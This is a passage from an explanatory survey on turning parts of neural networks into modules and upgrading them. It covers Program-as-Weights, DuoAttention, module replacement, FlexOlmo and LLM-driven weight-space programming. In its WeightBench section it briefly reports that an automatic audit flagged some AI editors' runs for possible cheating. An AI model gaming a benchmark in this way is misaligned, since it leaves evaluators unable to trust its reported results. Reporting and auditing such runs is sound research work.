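These gains are harder to trust than Engram's. The largest on any one test, 6.56 points, raised the model's score on difficult four-option science questions from 26.8 percent, barely better than guessing, to 33.3 percent. The models' outputs were partly random, and the results include the variation between runs only for the models with NGM. Averaging also ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same vector.

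NGM adds a small amount of computation. It increased the time per new token by about 2 percent for prompts of 256 to 1,024 tokens and by 9.9 percent for prompts of 2,048 tokens. Most of the increase at 2,048 tokens probably comes from the current software, which recalculates the averages for the whole text at each step.

### Compiling a function once

Unlike phrases, the inputs to many useful functions don't recur. A program that sorts a company's messages into urgent and not urgent, for example, will rarely receive the same message twice. It could still save work by storing the function instead of its results. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) does this for functions that people can describe in words but can't easily write as code.

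A developer writes a description such as "Classify if this email requires immediate attention." The system then does the following:

1. A language model with 4 billion weights restates the description clearly and adds a few examples.
2. A second 4-billion model reads both versions and produces an adapter, a set of adjustments to the weights of another model.
3. A small model with 0.6 billion weights, called the interpreter, loads the adapter. It reads the restated description and each new input, and writes the answer.

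The first two steps happen once per function and take 2.33 seconds. After that, the function runs on a laptop without the larger models. The adapter takes up 23 megabytes because it doesn't store a full replacement for each matrix. It stores two thin matrices A and B, and the interpreter uses W + BA in place of W. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers instead of 1,048,576. (Compression makes the file smaller still.)

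FuzzyBench, a test built for this work, gave these results:

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Small model with the description as a prompt | 9.8% |
| Python code that a language model wrote | 35.8% |
| Small model after ordinary training on the same data | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with the description as a prompt | 68.7% |
| Small model with compiled adapters | 73.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B with the description as a prompt | 85.5% |

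The small model beat one about fifty times its size, but on a test that favored it. GPT-5.2 wrote both the test and the ten million examples that trained the compiler, so the two have a similar style. On 1,618 user-submitted descriptions, the compiled functions, which run on a laptop, still nearly matched Qwen3-32B, scoring 50.7 percent to its 51.9 percent.

Whether compiling pays depends on how often the function runs. If compiling takes K seconds, each call to a large model takes C seconds and each call to the compiled function takes c, compiling saves time after

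K / (C − c)

calls. With a large model that takes 1 second and a compiled function that takes 0.2, that is 3 calls. A slower compiler needs more. Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026), in *Compile by Training*, start from the fast compiler's adapter and train it further on examples from larger models, which takes about a minute. With the same times per call, it would pay after about 75 calls. On a set of hard tasks where the fast compiler had produced no exact matches, the slower one reached 83.6 percent. That figure is for semantic accuracy, which is not the same measure as exact matching, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

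A compiled function's answers can also be stored in an ordinary cache. Its input is text, its weights don't change, and if it always picks the most probable token, the same input should produce the same answer. A remote model's answers are less safe to store because the provider may update the model without notice.

These adapters count as explicit modules, but nobody extracted them from circuits, and they are no easier to read than any other weights.

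### How much time a faster part can save

A common argument for extraction in online discussions is that most of what a network does should have a much faster equivalent in code. Its proponents start with the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which learned modular addition. That network has 512 MLP neurons and a stream of 128 numbers, so its MLP alone needs 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072 multiplications per answer, while a processor can do the same job in a few instructions. They generalise from this example because training can find only methods reachable through a series of small changes, a limit that programmers don't have.

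The example is right, but critics reply that it's an extreme case. Arithmetic has a short and complete description, and recognising a face or writing a poem probably doesn't. Planning may lie in between. A program that searches possible moves can be short, but it needs good guesses about which moves to explore, and those guesses may require a large network. The poor score of Python code on FuzzyBench partly supports the critics. FuzzyBench isn't a neutral test, however, because its designers chose tasks that are hard to capture in rules, and the code came from descriptions instead of from a network's circuits.

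Even where fast code exists, it may hardly change the speed of the whole model. Amdahl's law says how much. If a part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If the part takes no time at all, the result is 1/(1 − p). A part that took 5 percent of the time can therefore make the whole at most 5.3 percent faster.

When a model writes a short text for one user, the chip spends most of its time reading weights from memory. A part's share of the weights is then a rough guide to its share of the time. In Llama 3 8B, each MLP neuron has 3 × 4,096 weights, and each attention head has about a million that it doesn't share with other heads. These numbers give the following limits for parts that researchers have identified:

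| Part replaced | Share of weights | Largest gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven induction heads | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 3,200 neurons for one arithmetic operation | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Neurons for all four operations, if none are shared | 2% | 2% |

Even these gains require deleting the original parts, because an ordinary transformer runs all its MLP neurons for every token, whether or not the text contains a sum. The module also adds a delay if it runs on the computer's main processor, like a typical Python function, because the network has to send it numbers and wait for the result. A delay equal to 0.5 percent of the time per token would cancel the whole benefit of replacing subtraction.

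A calculator saves much more time when it replaces whole passes through the network rather than part of one pass. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens of working before a 20-token answer. If a calculator makes the working unnecessary, the model writes 20 tokens instead of 120 and can finish up to six times sooner. Nobody has to find or remove the arithmetic circuit to get this speedup.

#### Why less arithmetic can take longer

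Graphics chips are fast because they do the same operation on many numbers at once. On Nvidia's chips, threads run in groups of 32 that normally follow the same instruction. When an `if` statement sends some of them one way and the rest another, the group generally runs both branches in turn. Multiplying full matrices requires no branching, and the chips have dedicated circuits for it, which on the H100 are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. A program that needs a tenth of the arithmetic of a matrix multiplication but can't use those circuits could take more than one and a half times as long.

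This matters most when a model serves many users at once, because the chip then reads each weight once for all of them and spends a larger share of its time on arithmetic. Advocates of replacing circuits with code have called efficiency on real hardware one of their least certain assumptions.

Deleting a few attention heads can also save less time than you would expect from their size. The software usually computes all the heads in a layer with a few large matrix multiplications, so the engineer has to rearrange the matrices to close the gaps left by the deleted heads.

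### Heads that need only part of the text

Attention takes a larger share of the running time as the text gets longer, because the key-value cache grows while the weights stay the same size. Xiao and colleagues got a large gain on long texts by dividing attention heads into two kinds according to what they do. Retrieval heads look up relevant words anywhere in the text, much as induction heads do. Streaming heads attend mainly to recent tokens and the first few, so they don't need the keys and values in between.

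To tell them apart, DuoAttention gives each head a number α between 0 and 1 and replaces its output with

α · (output with the full text) + (1 − α) · (output with only the first and recent tokens)

In newer models, where several heads share the same keys and values, each group of heads gets one α. The researchers hid ten random passwords in a long text and asked the model to repeat them. They adjusted only the αs, not the model's weights, and penalized large values, so α stayed high only where a head needed distant text to reproduce the original model's activations. Heads with an α above a threshold then kept the full cache, and the others kept a short one of constant size.

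This is a form of ablation, so it can also pick out heads that attend to distant words without affecting the answer.

On a test that hides a fact in a long text, a Llama 2 model did about as well as before with full attention in a quarter of its heads. A Llama 3 model, whose heads share keys and values, needed it in half. The largest savings were:

| | Each head has its own keys | Groups of heads share keys |
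|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2.55 times less | 1.67 times less |
| Writing new tokens | 2.18 times faster | 1.50 times faster |
| Reading the prompt | 1.73 times faster | 1.63 times faster |

With both its weights and its cache compressed, Llama 3 8B could handle 3.3 million tokens on a single A100. These results are from 2024 and cover models of that time.

Amdahl's law shows why such gains need long texts. The weights of Llama 3 8B take up about 16 gigabytes. If the time per token depends only on how much the chip has to read, halving the cache has these effects:

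| Length of text in tokens | Full cache | Cache's share of reading | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.1 GB | 6% | 3% |
| 131,072 | 17 GB | 52% | 35% |
| 1,048,576 | 137 GB | 90% | 81% |

Of these methods, DuoAttention comes closest to extraction. It starts from a trained network, identifies something about what the heads do, and reduces the computation for many of them, the streaming heads, by limiting which tokens they can read. The original weights still determine what those heads do with the tokens. Engram's table and the adapters of Program-as-Weights were designed as modules from the start. Memory Grafting copies values out of a trained model without identifying the circuits that produced them. None of the gains came from rewriting a circuit as readable code.

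Even with DuoAttention's simple division of heads, a layer that contains both kinds has to compute attention separately for each and then join the results. *ZigzagAttention* (2025) found that mixing the two kinds in one layer can add latency, which may offset part of the saving.

A more basic problem is that a head's role may not be fixed. *Distance-KV* (2026) questions the assumption that it is, and Mohapatra and Bassett found heads that read different facts when the task changed. DuoAttention sorts the heads once, using hidden passwords, and applies the result to every text. A head that ignores distant words in that test could need them in a contract or a long program, after the software has already discarded them.

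## Whether explicit modules are easier to replace and upgrade

A replacement for part of a network can pass its own tests and still fail in use, as DuoAttention's one-off sorting of heads can. An upgrade works if the new part accepts the old part's inputs, returns outputs that the rest of the system can use, and doesn't make unrelated abilities worse. Baldwin and Clark calculate that 25 modules make redesign five times as valuable, but their calculation assumes that upgrades meet all three conditions.

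### When a better part makes the whole worse

Suppose one part of a network estimates how many minutes a journey will take, and a later part uses the estimate to choose a departure time. The estimates are always 10 minutes too high. Training adjusts both parts together to reduce the final error, so the later part learns to subtract 10. For a 50-minute journey, the first part returns 60, the later part allows 50, and the traveller arrives on time. If an engineer replaces the first part with a perfect estimator, it returns 50, the later part still subtracts 10, and the traveller arrives 10 minutes late.

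Random errors cause a milder problem. Suppose a quantity varies around zero with a variance of 1, and a part reports it with added noise of variance n. If the next part multiplies the report by w, the average squared error of the result is

(1 − w)² + w² · n

When n is 1, the best multiplier is 0.5, so training teaches the next part to halve a report that it can't fully trust. Better parts then have these effects:

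| Noise in the part's report | Error if the next part still halves it | Error if the next part adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Without further training, even a perfect replacement part removes only half of the error. Retraining the next part would remove the rest, but that changes something outside the module, which the engineer would then have to retest too.

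The entanglement Schuler and colleagues describe would make this happen throughout a network, but they don't measure the size of the effect. When Quirke and colleagues kept restoring the original weights of a copied addition circuit, the larger network became less accurate, which is consistent with this effect.

### One module for each class

A group of software engineers has been splitting trained networks into replaceable parts since 2020. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), which summarises the group's research, describes a first method that splits a classifier into one module per class, so the module for the digit 3 only has to recognise 3s. The group reports that people can reuse and swap these modules without retraining, and that the modules together match the original network's accuracy. The first experiments used small pictures of handwritten characters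 and clothing. The group extended the method to convolutional image networks in 2022 and to recurrent networks in 2023. In the recurrent version, adding a module could give a translation model another language.

The summary gives no accuracy figures. Equal accuracy is also a weak test, as Lee and colleagues pointed out. None of these networks is close in size to a current language model.

Even modules with such simple jobs must produce comparable outputs. Suppose the system picks the class whose module gives the highest score. For a picture of a 3, the module for 3 returns 0.80 and the module for 8 returns 0.60, so the system classifies it correctly. An engineer then replaces the module for 3 with one that makes fewer mistakes when used alone to decide whether a picture is a 3, with 0.5 as the threshold. The new module tends to give lower scores, and it gives this picture 0.55. That is still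 above the threshold, but it is below the 0.60 from the module for 8, so the system now classifies the picture as an 8. The upgrade fails because a score of 0.6 means different things in the two modules, even though both return the same type of number.

### Agreeing on an interface in advance

FlexOlmo, a 2025 mixture-of-experts model from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps part of the network fixed so that experts can be trained separately. Each organisation that owns data starts from the same public model, freezes it, and trains a new expert alongside it on its own data. The experts fit into one model because each learned to work with the same frozen model. The router's starting vector for each expert comes from that organisation's documents. If an organisation withdraws, the others can delete its expert, which also removes the influence of its data because no other weights learned from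 it. An ordinary model has no comparable way to remove that influence. EMO's experts, by contrast, learn together, so deleting some of them saves memory but doesn't remove what the rest learned from the same texts.

Freezing the public model makes the experts easy to replace, but every expert adapts to that particular model during training. This makes the public model itself hard to replace, since a better one would probably need new experts.

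Schuler and colleagues propose an interface, called a symbolic seam, that would state the agreement explicitly. It sits between two parts of a system, checks that whatever passes through has the declared form, applies a numbered version of the current rules, and records what it checked. For parts that learn from data, the declaration can cover statistics as well as form. In the journey example, it could require the estimated minutes to be correct on average. A check against real journeys would then have revealed the old estimator's error before any later part learned to compensate for it. In the digit example, it could require that about 60 percent of the pictures scored 0.6 belong to the class.

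This proposal is untested, and it guarantees only what someone thought to declare. It also suits systems made of several models better than the inside of a single model, because two layers of a transformer exchange thousands of numbers whose meanings nobody has listed, which leaves little to check at the boundary between them.

### Rewriting the weights in place

Engineers can also change the network's weights directly, without splitting it into modules. Earlier methods for editing single facts could damage unrelated abilities, and an edited model might repeat the new fact but answer related questions as though the old one were still true.

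In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT proposed using a language model to edit another network's weights, in a blog post called *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose model reads the other network's weights, selects what to change and writes new values, without gradient descent. The post also covers small game-playing networks, but its most relevant result for upgrades concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba.

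This model tends to repeat itself when reasoning about a problem, and often reaches the 32,768-token limit without answering. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to fix this. Astra could examine the weights in Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. It traced the repetition to one direction in the residual stream, which the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write to, and changed the output weights of 64 neurons in each MLP. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit covers 131,072 weights, about 0.016 percent of the model.

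| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, worked out what the edit does from the published weights. If W holds the output weights of the 64 neurons and u is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new weights are

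W′ = W − 6 · u · uᵀ · W

The product uᵀW measures how much of u each neuron writes, and the edit subtracts six times that amount. A neuron that wrote 0.1 of u now writes −0.5, and the rest of its output stays the same. The edit therefore reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong, whereas simply removing it would set it to zero.

The edit removed an obstacle but taught the model no mathematics. When Takehi and colleagues tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8 to 7.7 percent, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*.

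### Many ways to stop a loop

Other researchers repeated the repair within weeks. Kundu gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised MATH-500 from 6.7 percent to between 51.4 and 58.1 percent, depending on how many batches it could run. Its edits, at the other end of the model, made the choice of each token more random and adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. The extra randomness alone brought the score to about 21 percent. Software that runs language models usually lets people make both kinds of adjustment from outside the model, so a few lines of code might produce much of the improvement without an edit.

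Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, let Astra search for the mathematics edit three times. The results had little in common except the layer:

| Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1,023 | 29.45 |
| 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

The smallest edit also raised the model's score on SciBench, a set of science problems, to 21.5 percent, while an edit made specifically for SciBench reached 18.5 percent. We should expect this if one fault was holding back many abilities. On the larger Qwen3.5-9B, which already scored 97.7 percent on MATH-500, gains on new problems were small or absent. Astra kept the original weights in 6 of the 16 searches.

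Syed supplied a comparison that the original study lacked, which was ordinary training restricted to an equally small number of weights. He trained the model on its own correct answers, and tested it with a limit of 4,096 tokens:

| Weights that training could change | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| 140 with the largest gradients | 39.0% |
| 1,398 with the largest gradients | 42.9% |
| 1,398 chosen at random | 16.3% |
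| 139,750 with the largest gradients | 45.5% |
| 139,750 chosen at random | 43.4% |

Training took between two and nine minutes on one chip. A random set of weights about as large as Astra's worked nearly as well as a chosen set, so editing 0.016 percent of a model is not particularly precise for this fault. Turning off the model's reasoning mode gave 41.0 percent without changing any weights.

Astra's edit does have an advantage when the model can write longer answers. At the original limit of 32,768 tokens, it scored 52.1 percent, while Syed's largest edit scored 45.6. When Syed added the two edits, the sum scored 49.7 percent, less than Astra's edit alone. With his own edit at half strength, the sum scored 62.2 percent, although the half-strength edit alone scored only 46.7. The two edits change almost none of the same weights, but the value of each depends on the other, so they lack the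 independence that Baldwin and Clark's calculation assumes. Anyone who combines edits in one network has to test the combinations.

### Damage outside the target

A small edit can also be too specific. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four language models 16 examples of a simple task, such as giving a word's opposite, and asked them to edit a small model so that it would perform the task without examples in the prompt. In most of the annotated runs, the editing model measured how such examples shift the residual stream and wrote that shift into the small model's weights. The sparsest edits used a few MLP neurons that had been nearly silent, each of which detects the prompt's format and then adds the shift.

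Such a neuron resembles a tiny module, with a condition for running and a fixed output. Across the four editors, finished runs were on average at least as accurate as ordinary training on the same examples, which reached 86.5 to 88.2 percent. But when the researchers rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, the accuracy of the edits by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell to 13 percent, while the unedited model still reached 89 percent when given the examples. In another 18 runs, the researchers gave the editor four wordings in advance. Average accuracy across the wordings rose from 32 to 78 percent, but the typical edit grew to more than 8 million weights, and accuracy on the original wording fell from 93 to 84 percent.

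Some edits also made the model worse at other tasks. Edits by Google's Gemini 4 Argon lowered the model's accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 13 points when the prompt included examples. Two of these edits changed only 4,478 weights each, so the number of weights changed is a poor guide to how much an edit affects other tasks.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, built a benchmark that takes such damage into account. Apart from small deductions for the size of the edit and the computation used, the score for a task is

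score = gain · e^(−2.23 · damage)

where the gain is the share of the possible improvement that the editor achieved, and the damage is the loss on tests of other abilities. A complete repair that costs 10 points elsewhere therefore scores 0.80. That is generous, since few engineers would release an update that made a model 10 points worse at everything else. The two strongest editors got these averages:

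| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing a network | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognising an impossible edit | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing a network from zeros | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks, all of them about reasoning loops. An automatic audit flagged some runs for possible cheating. These scored zero and nobody had reviewed them, so the true scores may be higher. Marasini and colleagues conclude that current models can't yet patch language models reliably. The Claude models did no better than guessing at whether an ability was blocked or the network had never had it. An engineer needs to know this before starting, because the Qwen repair worked only on an ability that was already there.

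### Writing code and writing weights

If a language model can write weights, it can also write an ordinary program for the same job, and the program would be an explicit module. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, compared the two on 20 unpublished puzzle games. The writers saw each game's source code, but not the levels on which the test would run. For the four strongest writers, the results were:

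| What the model wrote | Episodes solved on new levels |
|---|---|
| A Python program | 97–100% |
| A network of its own design | 68–90% |
| Weights for a fixed network | 33–56% |

The networks that the writers designed were already close to programs. 93 percent of their weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Programs under the same limits on loops and computation solved 91 percent of episodes, while the networks solved 79 percent.

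One reason to want a network instead of a program is that training can improve it later. Lehmann trained the written weights for the fixed network with a standard reinforcement-learning method, and they lost most of their ability. Adding random noise as large as the first training update also destroyed most of it. Someone can revise the Python program by changing a line, or improve an ordinary trained network by training it further, but the written weights were hard to improve by training, at least with this method.

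Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that models could write good game-playing programs about a generation before they could write equally purposeful weights. Astra's network for the game Breakout has 20,486 weights, of which 815 are nonzero. Two language models independently translated it back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Extraction is easiest in cases like this, where the network began as a plan that someone could state.

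No one can write out a step-by-step plan for reading handwritten digits, and Astra's networks for the task got only about 50 percent right. Comparing each picture with the average picture of each digit gets 82 percent, and training the same network gets 97 percent. Weight-space programming, like code, therefore does poorly on tasks that lack such a plan. It can also be checked and repaired like code. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses a model checker to guide repairs to small decision-making networks.

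### Whether the editor understands the network

An editor that understands a network could predict an edit's side effects, while one that tries many edits and keeps the best knows only how that edit performed on the problems it tried. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, looked for signs of understanding by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text. Ahmed had rearranged the ten outputs of one network. Claude correctly identified which outputs were vehicles, but it named them using the dataset's usual order and got every name wrong. It had read the weights near the output accurately but filled in their meaning from memory. Ahmed tested only whether Claude could read weights, and says that a successful edit may have come from search rather than understanding.

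In the Qwen repair, search appears to be enough. *Tree-Ising* (2026) restates the repair as a mathematical optimisation problem, and its scan of the model picks out the same two layers, 15 and 19. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) describes another follow-up, in which researchers studied the logs of Astra's session and designed an ordinary optimisation method that beat Astra's repair while running the model fewer times. Syed found that the 64 neurons in each layer write 40 to 56 percent more along the direction u when the model is looping. Astra had therefore found something real about the fault, and the follow-ups don't show that it searched blindly.

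A higher score on practice problems doesn't reliably show that a model understands more. In one search on Qwen3.5-9B, Hu and colleagues found a candidate edit that raised the model's score on the practice problems by almost 30 points but lowered its MATH-500 score by 0.35 points. Astra had already rejected the edit, but a less cautious engineer might have installed it.

### Upgrades without explicit modules

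The Qwen repair shows that people can upgrade functions that aren't explicit modules, and so does a few minutes of training on 140 weights. The remaining argument for modules is that an engineer may have less to check after an upgrade. If a module's interface covers everything the rest of the system relies on, the engineer needs to test only the new version and its connections. An edit to shared weights might change any ability. An engineer who keeps the old weights can easily undo an edit, but if other edits came later, removing only the first one leaves a combination that nobody has tested.

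How easily a part can be replaced or upgraded depends more on its interface than on whether it is code. Oksanen used a neural network with 253 weights to steer a tractor. The network takes in the tractor's position, its steering angle and the path ahead, and returns a steering command, so it is an explicit module even though it is neural. It had been trained to drive a different tractor whose steering responded faster. Astra and Claude Fable each adapted it using 25 simulated evaluations. One edited the trained weights and the other replaced the controller with a new design, and both versions steered the real tractor without anyone having to intervene. Gradient descent produced a more accurate controller but needed far more simulation.

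Most of the functions inside a language model have no clear boundary. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) suggests training a network in advance to tolerate edits instead. The proposal builds on an earlier method that trains a network so that later corrections do little harm to its other answers. It adds practice on the kinds of edits that language models make.
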